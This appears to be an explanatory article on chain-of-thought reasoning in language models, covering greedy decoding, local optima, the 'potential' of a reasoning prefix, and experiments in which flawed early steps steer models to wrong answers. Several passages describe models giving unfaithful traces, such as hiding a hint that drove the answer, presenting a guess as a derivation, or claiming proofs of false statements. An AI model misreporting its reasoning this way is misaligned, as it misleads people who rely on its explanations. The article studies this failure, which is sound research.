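# Chain-of-thought reasoning and local optima: why a single line of reasoning can give a plausible but unfaithful answer

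## How a model reasons in text, and the two ways it can go wrong

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a large language model writes out intermediate steps before answering a hard question. The steps are ordinary text, such as a line of arithmetic, a restated clue, or a guess followed by a check. The method began in 2022 as a prompting technique, and the strongest models now normally use it for mathematics and logic. The text between the question and the answer is called the chain of thought, and one complete sample of it is called a trace.

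Because of how a model generates text, its reasoning trace can mislead a reader in two ways. An early mistake can steer everything after it, leading the model smoothly to a wrong answer. The text can also misstate where the answer came from, so even a right answer can come with a false explanation.

### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a series of decisions, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

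Write q for the question, t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the trace, and a for the answer. The probability that the model produces this trace and then this answer is a product:

p(trace, a | q) = p(t₁ | q) × p(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | q, t₁ … tₙ₋₁) × p(a | q, t₁ … tₙ)

Every factor depends on the whole prefix, which is the part of the trace generated so far. Ordinary generation never deletes a token, so if the fifth token is a wrong number, every later factor depends on that number, including the factor for the answer.

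The last factor depends on the question as well as the trace, and nothing in the product requires the answer to depend much on the trace. If the question contains a strong cue, such as a remark that the answer is probably 30, the last factor can assign most of the probability to 30 almost regardless of the steps in between. The formula therefore allows both failures.

The program can pick a token by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, or by sampling, which draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities. The model gives each token i a raw score zᵢ, and at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). For example, if two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at T = 1, they have probabilities of about 0.84 and 0.16 at T = 0.5, and about 0.60 and 0.40 at T = 2. As T approaches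 zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding should give the same trace every time for the same question. Sampling gives many traces, which can end in different answers, but too much randomness makes the text itself worse. The better choice depends on how many attempts the model gets. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set the temperature to 0 when their model had one guess at a problem and to 0.7 when it had a hundred, values they chose by trial.

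### From prompting trick to training method

In early 2022, people usually prompted a language model with a few questions and their answers, followed by a new question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) added worked steps between each question and its answer. Large models then wrote their own steps for new problems, and eight handwritten examples were enough for most of the paper's arithmetic tests. Later that year, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu et al., 2022) replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step." This raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of school word problems from 10.4% to 40.7%. In the same comparison, adding steps to the examples raised the score of PaLM, then Google's largest model, from 17.9% to 56.9%.

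Wei and colleagues ran two controls to test why chain-of-thought prompting helped. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of steps, which gave it extra tokens but no content. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as no reasoning at all. For those models and problems, the steps only helped if they were in words and came before the answer. This is decent evidence that the text contributed to the answers on average, but it doesn't establish that any particular trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues called the chain "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but left open what computation supports an answer.

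Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the models of that period "have no mechanism to correct their own errors" and that solutions which go off course soon become unrecoverable. Developers created reasoning models partly in response. They train these models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought with checks and changes of approach. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full training recipe four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

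For each training question, the model samples 16 traces, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. A trace earns a reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. The reasoning steps themselves are not graded. Training then subtracts the average of the 16 rewards from each trace's reward and divides the result by their spread. The final value determines whether that trace's tokens become more or less likely, and how strongly.

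During training, the traces grew to thousands of tokens. The model began to try alternatives and recheck its work, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. Accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% with self-consistency, which samples several traces and returns their most common answer.

A reasoning model can write "wait" and return to an earlier equation, so it has a means of correction that models lacked in 2021. This helps less than one might hope, because the wrong step stays in the prefix and the model can correct it only by generating more text after it.

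Because the reward depends on the answer, a trace that omits the real reason for a right answer gets the same reward as one that states it. DeepSeek also scored the traces themselves in some ways. On general requests, a separate safety model checked the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmful content. An early version of the model mixed English and Chinese, so the company added a reward for staying in one language. This reward makes traces easier to read but not more faithful, and DeepSeek kept it even though accuracy fell slightly, because people prefer text they can read.

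### Plausible, correct and faithful

A reader might want three things from a trace, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose pens come in boxes of 12, and Maria buys 3 boxes and gives away 8 pens. She has 28 pens left.

A trace is plausible if it reads well and convinces the reader. For example, "Three boxes hold 36 pens. Maria gives away 8, so 36 − 8 = 26" is plausible, but the answer should be 28, and a hurried reader could miss the slip. Wei and colleagues found that their smaller models wrote fluent chains of thought that made no logical sense.

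The same problem occurs on a larger scale in harder mathematics. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ask models to prove false research-level statements, so any claimed proof must contain an error. In March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved them. By August, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in none of 168 responses, but no open model yet scores better on this test than a baseline that always declines to give a proof.

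A trace is correct if the answer is right and the steps are valid. The final answer is an imperfect guide to the steps. For example, "3 × 12 = 34, and 34 − 8 = 28" reaches the right answer because its two errors cancel. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces with right answers and found two that were right by coincidence. They also read 50 traces with wrong answers, and 46% of those were sound apart from a minor mistake such as a miscalculation or a missing step.

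A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Suppose the pen problem comes with a note saying the answer is 28, and the model writes "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 8 = 28" without mentioning the note. If the note is changed to 30 and the model then writes "3 × 12 = 38, and 38 − 8 = 30", the note was steering the answer and the model changed the arithmetic to fit. The first trace was plausible and correct, but it left out the note, which could have overridden the arithmetic.

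In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility from faithfulness for explanations of model decisions in general, before chain-of-thought prompting existed. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

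Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that people can't judge whether a trace is faithful by reading it, because they have no independent view of what the model did. Readers judge its plausibility instead. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any readable explanation leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg ask whether it is faithful enough for a given use.

Faithfulness is also different from correctness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes researcher Oana-Maria Camburu's definition of a faithful explanation as one that describes the model's decision process, whether or not it gives a sound argument for the task. If a model computes 3 × 12 as 38 and uses the 38 to reach an answer of 30, its written reasoning is faithful even though the arithmetic is wrong.

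### Neither failure implies the other

Chain-of-thought reasoning can go wrong in two ways. The model can make an early mistake and build later steps on it, reaching a wrong answer that it could have avoided by starting over. It can also write reasoning that misstates what caused its answer.

Each failure can occur without the other. The model that carried 38 forward had a held chain but misreported nothing, and the model that used the note without saying so misreported its reasoning but made no wrong step. Both can also occur together, as when a misleading hint determines how a trace begins and the model then argues for that opening without mentioning the hint.

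Reducing one of these problems can make the other worse. The more an answer depends on the written steps, the more damage one bad step can do. A model whose answer barely depends on its steps could still answer correctly despite a mistake in them, but the steps would then be a poor guide to how it got the answer. So a method that makes answers more robust to bad steps does not automatically make the stated reasoning more faithful, and might make it less so.

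### The tests that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of public question sets.

- GSM8K has about 8,500 school word problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and comes from Cobbe and colleagues.
- MATH-500 is a random draw of 500 problems from MATH, a larger set of competition questions, as *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) describes it.
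- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with 30 problems a year whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.
- GPQA is a set of four-option science questions at graduate level. Its hardest part, GPQA Diamond, has 198 of them. On the full set, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the field scored 65% and skilled outsiders with web access 34%.
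- ZebraLogic has 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, in which clues fix who lives in which house and drinks what. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, introduced it.

ZebraLogic is useful for studying reasoning that starts badly because the difficulty of its puzzles can be calculated. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)ᴹ possible arrangements, from 4 for the smallest grids to about 10¹⁷ for the largest. Many of the puzzles require the solver to make an assumption, reach a contradiction and go back. In early 2025, o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles and DeepSeek-R1 solved 78.7%, while the best model without reasoning training solved 36.2%. Accuracy fell steeply as the grids grew. Those scores are nearly two years old, and *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) already uses an extension with larger puzzles.

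The strongest models have nearly solved the other four benchmarks. GSM8K was the first, and progress on it was faster than its creators expected. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that ordinary fine-tuning would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80%. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, thanks largely to good synthetic training problems. *ELBench* (2026) found that frontier systems score close to the maximum on MATH-500. On AIME 2026, three models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) score between 97% and 99%. The testing firm Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models, and the best score in its *GPQA Diamond* (2026) archive is 95.45%. Dekoninck and colleagues have replaced all their competition tests with questions from new research papers, on which GPT-6.1 Sol scores 80.6% and the best open model scores 54.3%.

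Much of the detailed work on reasoning traces uses smaller open models, for which AIME can still be hard. One reason is that researchers need the full trace, and often the model's weights, to find out whether a step matters. They have to cut the trace in the middle, edit it and sample the continuation many times, or look at the model's internal activity. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that closed providers do not consistently make reasoning traces available.

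The percentages from such experiments therefore may not hold for other models. A finding that a small model recovers from a planted error a third of the time would be weak evidence about the recovery rate of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. It is much safer to assume that each token depends on the ones before it in larger models too, because those that reason in text generate it the same way. A model that gets nearly every GSM8K problem right will have few stuck chains on that benchmark, but its traces could still misreport how it got those answers, which its score doesn't measure.

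## What a local optimum is in a chain of reasoning

Researchers often describe a model as stuck in a local optimum when an early step leads its chain of thought to a wrong answer. The term comes from optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best value of a quantity. A local optimum is a point that is better than all its neighbours but not better than every other point, like the top of a small hill near a mountain.

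To use the term "local optimum" precisely, we have to specify which quantity the model is climbing and which points count as neighbours. A model doesn't climb correctness when it generates text, although that seems the natural quantity. At each token it has a list of probabilities and no score for how close the text is to the right answer. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that nothing in ordinary training on text refers to the world, so a high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct. Reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used does reward right answers, but only during training, so on a new problem the model again has only the token probabilities.

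Greedy decoding chooses the most probable token at each step. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) criticised its "local-optimality" in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, and the term can be made exact. If a trace's neighbours are the traces that differ from it only in the last token, then the greedy trace is a local optimum, because its last token was the most probable one available. A trace that differs from an early token onwards may well be more probable, but greedy decoding never evaluates it. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this tendency to discard good sequences early as the method's main weakness.

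### The greedy trace, the best trace and the best answer

Suppose a model can begin a problem with step A, with probability 0.55, or step B, with probability 0.45. Each first step leads to a few possible endings, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps along a path gives the probability of the whole trace.

| First step | Ending | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.55) | answer 7 (0.4) | 0.22 |
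| A (0.55) | answer 9, first route (0.3) | 0.165 |
| A (0.55) | answer 9, second route (0.3) | 0.165 |
| B (0.45) | answer 12 (0.6) | 0.27 |
| B (0.45) | answer 10 (0.4) | 0.18 |

Greedy decoding takes A and then 7, because each is the most probable choice at its step. The most probable whole trace runs from B to 12. The most probable answer, called the modal answer, is 9. An answer's probability is the total probability of all the traces that end in it. These totals make up the answer distribution: 0.33 for 9 (the sum of two traces), 0.27 for 12, 0.22 for 7 and 0.18 for 10.

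Which method succeeds depends on where the truth lies.

- If the truth is 9, self-consistency succeeds, given enough samples. Greedy decoding fails, and so does a search for the most probable trace.
- If the truth is 12, a search for the most probable trace succeeds. Beam search, which keeps several partial traces at each step instead of one, would find it here by keeping both A and B. A large vote would return 9.
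- If the truth is 10, all of these methods fail. The model still reaches 10 in 18% of samples, so ten samples include it at least once with probability 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%. But something other than the model's own probabilities has to recognise it.

Greedy decoding is right only if the correct answer is 7. If the correct answer is 12, greedy decoding missed a trace to which the model gave a higher probability. If it is 10, the model's probabilities favour wrong answers. A wrong greedy answer therefore does not show that a better search would have helped.

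*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a test to separate these cases. The test sums the token log-probabilities for the model's greedy response and for a correct solution, then compares the totals. In the tree, the difference is ln(0.27/0.22), about +0.20, if the correct answer is 12, and about −0.20 if it is 10. But the test would give the wrong result if the correct answer were 9. Each route to 9 has a probability of only 0.165, so the difference is −0.29, even though the model reaches 9 more often than any other answer.

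Lowering the temperature does not reliably find the most probable trace either. Karan and Du (2025) explain why in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a similar small tree. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each choice and rescales them, which raises A from 0.55 to 0.60. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole traces instead gives B 0.51, and raising them to the fourth power gives B 0.62. The results differ because A has more total probability but splits it among three traces, and lowering the temperature at each choice doesn't account for that split. Karan and Du built a sampler that approximates the sharpened distribution over whole traces. With small open models and no further training, it came close to the results of reinforcement learning on MATH-500, so more probable traces do tend to be better for those models.

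The single most probable trace isn't necessarily the best choice. When Wang and colleagues returned the most probable of their sampled traces, accuracy rose much less than it did with voting. On a set of algebra questions, widening beam search from one partial trace to ten cut the accuracy of UL2-20B, a weak Google model, from 23.6% to 16.1%. With PaLM on GSM8K, weighting each vote by the full probability of its trace gave 59.9% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted vote.

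The tree suggests why the weighted vote did badly. Sampling already produces each trace in proportion to its probability, so weighting the votes by probability in effect squares it. The two routes to 9 then score 0.054 in total and the single route to 12 scores 0.073, so the vote returns 12.

### The potential of a prefix

The greedy trace, the most probable trace and the modal answer are all defined without reference to the correct answer, so we need another quantity to tell whether a chain is going wrong. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define the potential of a prefix as the probability that the model reaches the correct answer when it continues from there. Reinforcement learning has long used a similar quantity, the value of a state.

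Suppose the correct answer in the tree is 9. The potential is 0.33 at the start, 0.60 after A and 0 after B. Step B is therefore a trap, meaning a prefix with a potential near zero on a problem the model can sometimes solve from the start. If the correct answer is 12 instead, A is the trap, and greedy decoding always chooses A.

When people say that a chain is stuck in a local optimum, they usually mean that it is in a trap. A trap need not be an optimum of anything, and it need not look bad. If the correct answer is 9, for example, B is a dead end, yet the most probable trace in the tree starts with B.

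The potential has a simple property that helps in reading it. Its average over the possible next steps equals its present value:

potential(prefix) = Σ p(step | prefix) × potential(prefix + step)

When the model samples its next step, the potential before the step equals the average of the potentials after it, weighted by the probability of each branch. In the tree, 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.33. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A step that the model would almost certainly have taken barely changes the potential, even if the solution depends on it, so a large jump marks a point where the model often takes a different step.

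The property holds only if the model samples by the same rule that defines the potential. Greedy decoding allows just one continuation, so its potential is always 0 or 1.

Bachmann and colleagues prove that the potential rises on average among traces that end correctly. In these traces, a step s appears with probability p(s) × potential(s) / potential(now), so the average potential after the next step is the average of potential(s)², divided by potential(now). The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so this value is at least potential(now). In the tree, the average potential goes from 0.33 to 0.60 to 1 in correct traces, and from 0.33 to about 0.20 to 0 in wrong ones.

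The rise follows from looking only at successful traces, so Bachmann and colleagues read too much into it when they take it as a sign that a chain of thought accumulates evidence. A model that wrote filler and then guessed a digit at random would show the same rise, because its successful traces would start at 0.1 and end at 1. The shape of individual curves is more informative about the reasoning.

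The potential follows only the correct answer. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, follow the whole answer distribution from prefix to prefix, which also shows where the lost probability goes. After B, for instance, 12 has 0.6 and 10 has 0.4. They name several ways in which a trace can succeed or fail:

- In an escape, the correct answer leads at the start but not at the end. This happens in the tree if 9 is correct and the trace goes through B.
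- In a rescue, the correct answer trails at first and leads by the end, as 12 does on the trace through B.
- A correct answer that never leads at any point is "never discovered". This is the fate of 10 whenever the trace ends in another answer.

They measured sixteen open models on GSM8K, the algebra part of MATH and two other question sets. Models with similar accuracy could differ considerably in how often they failed in each of these ways. The type of failure matters for choosing a remedy. After an escape, a fresh start has a good chance of working and a vote over many starts should succeed, but neither is promising for an answer that never leads. The individual estimates are rough because each rests on 16 continuations, which gives a probability near one half a standard error of about 12 points.

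### Curves on competition problems

Bachmann and colleagues measured potentials mainly on AIME problems, with six open models from the Qwen and Llama families. They cut each trace into pieces, sampled 128 continuations from the end of each piece and counted how many reached the right answer. The curves for individual traces were much less steady than the average curve over correct traces.

In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B works on a geometry problem about a box. It sets the problem up correctly and the potential climbs. Then it applies a standard inequality, which is valid but gives too weak a bound, and the potential drops sharply. The rest of the trace doesn't use this bound, and the potential recovers in two jumps, one when the model deduces that two of the sides must be equal and one when it finds the root of a cubic equation. The last jump comes from simple arithmetic that the model usually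 gets wrong.

The steps that are hard for a model can therefore differ from the ones that look hard to a reader. In another trace, the potential hardly changed while the model derived and simplified a pair of equations and solved for the first unknown. The large gain came when the model substituted that value to get the second unknown.

For their statistics, Bachmann and colleagues took 128 responses to each of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. They kept the correct responses and left out problems that a model always solved. They then divided each trace into 20 pieces and counted four patterns:

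- A sharp gain is a rise of at least 40 points from one piece to the next, leaving out the last two steps.
- A tangent is a fall of at least 30 points over any stretch.
- A late spike means that the potential was still below 5% just before the final piece.
- A steady curve never falls by more than 10 points from one piece to the next.

| Model | Sharp gain | Tangent | Late spike | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
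| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 55% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 18% | 0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 9.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 5% | 20% | 45% |

Sharp gains are common in every model, so a few steps account for much of the difficulty. Bachmann and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models go off on tangents more often. Their numbers support this only when the comparison is with the Qwen2.5 models, since both Llama models have more tangents than Qwen3-32B. The last column may be somewhat too low because, with 128 continuations, an estimate near one half has a standard error of 4.4 points, so some 10-point dips will be noise.

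A more important limit is that the table covers only correct traces, in which the model came back from every tangent. It leaves out traces where the model entered a trap and stayed there, so we can't use it to work out how often that happens.

Late spikes also bear on faithfulness. Bachmann and colleagues read samples of these traces and found that the model was mostly guessing. In one, Qwen3-0.6B reasons at length without raising its potential, then gives the correct answer, 80, but writes that its reasoning doesn't support it. Without that statement, the earlier text would look like the derivation of an answer it didn't produce. Late spikes were much rarer on the easier MATH-500, at about 1% to 2% of correct traces for all six models.

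A good prefix can help a model reach correct answers it would otherwise miss. When Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the first 20% of a reasoning trace from a stronger model, its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose clearly, and it solved problems it had previously failed.

They also built a procedure that does climb a correctness score. It samples several candidates for the next piece of the trace, estimates the potential of each, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting traces were short, and their potential rose almost throughout. But estimating the potential requires knowing the right answer, so the procedure is a research tool and not a way to solve new problems. In principle, it could also select a piece that simply states the answer, because with enough candidates one of them would do so and have the highest potential.

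### Valid steps down the wrong branch

The inequality in the box problem was true but did not help reach the answer. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, found that steps like this were the main source of error in the models of that time. They generated logic problems about invented categories, with rules such as "Tumpuses are wumpuses" and a question such as whether Alex is hot. The invented words stop a model from relying on facts about real animals from its training data. Each problem has one intended proof, and a program can check every sentence the model writes by translating it into logic.

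The main model tested was InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, with eight worked examples in the prompt and greedy decoding. On the five-step problems with invented words, 93.2% of its steps followed strictly from what came before. But when the rules appeared in the reverse of the order the proof needed, only 54.5% of its proofs were valid.

In the wrong proofs, the first departure from the intended proof was most often a valid step that did not help. For example, one proof correctly reaches "Alex is a dumpus". The next rule it needs is that no dumpus is hot, but the model writes that dumpuses are vumpuses, which is also true. It follows that branch until the rules run out, then invents a false rule and concludes that Alex is feisty and the answer is "True". The model sometimes returned to the intended proof after such a step, but this became less likely the longer it had been away.

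Saparov and He then tested whether sampling would help by drawing 40 proofs for each of 100 problems at a temperature of 0.7. The share of valid proofs rose only from 0.545 to 0.56. On the problems it got wrong, the model gave the wrong proof a higher probability than the right one. In the example they print, the average log-probability per token is −0.047 for a correct proof and −0.022 for a wrong one. This corresponds to the case in the tree where the true answer is 10 and searching harder for a probable trace doesn't help.

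The result is weaker evidence about voting than it may seem. Saparov and He grouped the samples that contained the same proof, added up the per-token average probabilities in each group, and returned the proof with the highest total. A plain vote would have grouped the proofs only by whether they ended in "True" or "False". In the tree, a rule like Saparov and He's would count the two routes to 9 separately and so would probably return 12. The test also had only 100 problems, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily have missed a modest gain.

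They also tried worked examples that follow a wrong branch, back out and try another. This gave 0.55, no real improvement, so examples of backtracking were not enough for InstructGPT. Developers later trained reasoning models to explore instead. *AdaptThink* (2025) describes how these models explore first and then write a final solution with only the steps that worked. Their large lead on ZebraLogic suggests that this training helps.

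The finding that language models cannot explore several branches is therefore out of date. A valid step can still be a bad choice, and checking each step for errors will not reveal this. A reasoning model always uses tokens on a wrong branch, but the branch makes its answer wrong only if the model fails to backtrack. Researchers can start a model from a wrong prefix and measure how often this happens.

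## How a bad beginning holds the rest of the chain

Around 2023, before reasoning models, researchers described the errors of language models as snowballing, meaning that a model makes one false statement and then more that fit it. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced this process in reasoning models. They used a strong model to find the errors in a trace and judge which earlier error, if any, had led to each one. When they corrected only a later error, the earlier error that had caused it kept producing new ones. Correcting the original error slowed this down, even after it had led to others.

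Researchers usually estimate how strongly a beginning affects the answer by sampling continuations of it. The result depends heavily on which beginnings they choose.

### Continuing from failed traces

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (Luo et al., 2025) tested QwQ-32B and several smaller reasoning models on AIME 2024. Each model answered every question 32 times. The researchers picked ten questions that the model got right only some of the time, took one wrong trace from each, and kept its first 15%. The model continued each beginning 16 times.

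When a model with 14 billion parameters continued from the beginning of an incorrect reasoning trace, its accuracy was 19.88 points lower than when it started from scratch. Luo and colleagues call this the "Prefix Dominance Trap" and conclude that reasoning models have only a limited ability to correct themselves. Beginnings from correct traces helped, but the model reached the right answer from them only 74.38% of the time. These figures are rough because each model was tested on ten questions.

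In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) took wrong reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2024, kept the first 0, 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens, and sampled 16 continuations from each prefix. Accuracy fell as the prefix got longer. They call this "Tunnel Vision" and suggest that early tokens "irreversibly commit" the model to one line of thought.

A bad beginning does not hold the rest of the chain irreversibly. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces after 75% of their tokens and had the models write the rest again, using five open reasoning models and four sets of maths and science problems. The models reached the same answer again in 14% to 62% of cases when it was wrong and in 45% to 96% when it was right, depending on the model and the test. The models often left their original answer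 even that late, though the new one could also be wrong.

### Why part of the drop is built in

Luo et al. and Wen et al. both took their prefixes from failed traces. That choice lowers the expected accuracy regardless of how the model continues from the prefix.

Suppose a model answers one question many times, and we cut every trace at the same point. Let p be the model's accuracy from the start and V the potential of the prefix at the cut. The average of V over all prefixes is p, because the potential before a step equals the average of the potentials after it. A prefix with potential V ends in a wrong answer with probability 1 − V, so prefixes with a low potential are overrepresented among wrong traces. To get the expected accuracy of a new continuation from a wrong trace, we weight each prefix by 1 − V. Writing E for an average over prefixes:

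E[V | wrong] = E[V(1 − V)] / (1 − p) = (p − E[V²]) / (1 − p)

The variance of V, which measures how much the potential differs between prefixes, is Var(V) = E[V²] − p². Substituting this gives

E[V | wrong] = p − Var(V) / (1 − p)

We can check the formula on the small tree from the previous section. If the correct answer is 9, step A has a probability of 0.55 and a potential of 0.60, while step B has a probability of 0.45 and a potential of 0. Then p = 0.33 and Var(V) = 0.55 × 0.60² − 0.33², or about 0.089. The formula gives 0.33 − 0.089/0.67, which is about 0.20. Counting directly gives the same result. Wrong traces have a total probability of 0.67, and those that begin with A account for 0.22 of it, so a new continuation succeeds with probability (0.22/0.67) × 0.60. Accuracy is therefore 13 points lower than the original 0.33, even though the tree contains no attempts at correction.

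A prefix can lower accuracy without containing a mistake. Suppose a model picks at random between two valid methods, one of which it completes correctly 80% of the time and the other 40%. Its overall accuracy is 60%. If we cut the wrong traces just after the choice of method, three quarters of them use the harder method, so new continuations succeed only 50% of the time.

The size of the drop also doesn't measure how good a model is at correcting itself. Two models could each repair half of their early mistakes and always succeed when they make none. If one makes an early mistake in 40% of its traces, its accuracy is 80%, and this drops 30 points to 50% when it continues from a failed trace. If the other makes an early mistake in every trace, its accuracy is 50% in both cases, so it shows no drop even though it is equally good at correction.

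The formula also predicts the slope that Wen and colleagues found. Because the potential is a martingale, its variance can't shrink as the prefix grows. With no prefix, the variance is 0 and the expected accuracy is p. At the end of the trace, every potential is 0 or 1, so the variance is p(1 − p) and the expected accuracy is 0. The curve therefore falls from p to 0 for any model that sometimes fails, even one that repairs most of its mistakes.

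The experiment does measure how much the outcome depends on the prefix. Dividing the drop by p gives Var(V) / (p(1 − p)), the share of the variance in the outcome that the prefix accounts for. For a question that a model solves 60% of the time, a drop of 20 points would put this share at one third. That is a lot for the first 15% of a trace, so the result of Luo and colleagues is informative, but it isn't evidence that the models tried to correct an error and failed. Some of the drop could also come from noisier sampling, since Luo and colleagues set the temperature of the continuations to 1 to make them more varied.

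Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) give an example of how much the choice of traces matters in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500, stopping it at regular intervals to ask for an answer. In 379 traces, it gave a correct answer within the first 2,048 tokens. They sampled four new continuations of each trace from the point where it first did so. They selected these traces without regard to how they originally ended, so the selection did not favour failures. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

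Twelve of those 379 original traces later ended with a wrong answer. From these twelve points, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98.0% from the others. If the researchers had tested only traces that failed, they would have reported a loss of about 52 percentage points instead of 3.6. The twelve points show a real weakness on particular problems, but they are not typical.

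### The first step as a forecast

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, compared the beginnings of successful and failed traces. They sampled 64 traces for each question on AIME 2024 and 2025 and kept the questions that each model answered correctly in some traces and incorrectly in others, which left 38 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 37 for Qwen3-8B. They defined the first step as everything before the word "Alternatively", which these models often write when they change approach. To test a first step, they ended the reasoning there and made the model answer immediately.

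The DeepSeek model's final accuracy was 40% lower on average when this early answer was wrong. The drop was 43% on the hardest questions and 33% on the easiest. Across all questions, the correlation between a correct early answer and a correct final answer was 0.60. Liao and colleagues infer that errors in the first step are hard to recover from and that people have overestimated how well models correct themselves.

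A wrong early answer may not mean that the first step contains an error, because a model can also answer wrongly when it has barely started. Liao and colleagues print an example of an "incorrect first step" that is unfinished but contains nothing false. The problem is to count the ways to colour the 12 unit segments of a 2 × 2 grid so that each square has two red and two blue sides. The model counts the segments correctly, considers representing them as a graph and decides that this may not be the best approach. The researchers list two mistakes: the model assumes that each square has two shared and two unshared sides, which is true, and the graph is needlessly abstract.

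The overall correlation also combines questions of different difficulty. The early answer and the final one are both more likely to be right on an easier question, which produces a correlation even if the first step has no effect on the rest. Grouping the questions into three levels of difficulty removes only part of this problem.

Forecasting from a trace's beginning whether it will go well can save computation, even if the forecast doesn't identify a cause. For each question, Liao and colleagues sampled the first 512 tokens of 64 traces and scored them with a verifier trained to judge individual steps. They finished only the best 16 and took a majority vote among those. Across six models, average accuracy on four tests stayed within 1.1 points of a vote over all 64 full traces, while the method used less than 30% of the tokens.

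Most of that saving comes from finishing fewer traces. An unscored vote over 16 traces used 25% of the tokens of a vote over 64 and was 1.7 to 2.5 points less accurate. Scoring raised accuracy over the unscored vote by 0.9 to 3.3 points, depending on the model. Three of the four tests have only 30 questions, so one question on any of them changes the average by about 0.8 points. Still, all six models improved, which is decent evidence that the first 512 tokens contain some information about how a trace will end. Scoring only the first 256 tokens worked less well.

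### Changing the prefix on purpose

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by choosing prefixes without regard to how their traces ended, or by comparing two versions of the same prefix. Liao and colleagues compared two versions in a second test. They took the final write-up of a correct solution, removed the boxed answer and any sentences that repeated it, and placed the rest at the start of a new chain. They left the result correct in one version and changed it by 1 or 10 in the other. For example, the altered version of a geometry solution correctly finds m = 100 and n = 13 but then states that m + n = 103. Both versions ended with "Alternatively", and the model continued from there.

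| Model | Accuracy, correct result | Accuracy, altered result | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.4% | 64.4% | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 100.0% | 85.8% | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.0% | 46.6% | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100.0% | 74.7% | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100.0% | 78.7% | 21.3 |

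The stated result must have caused the drop, because it is the only difference between the two versions. Even the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, lost more than 21 points. The largest models in each family were least affected, but the 7B model did far worse than the 1.5B model, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

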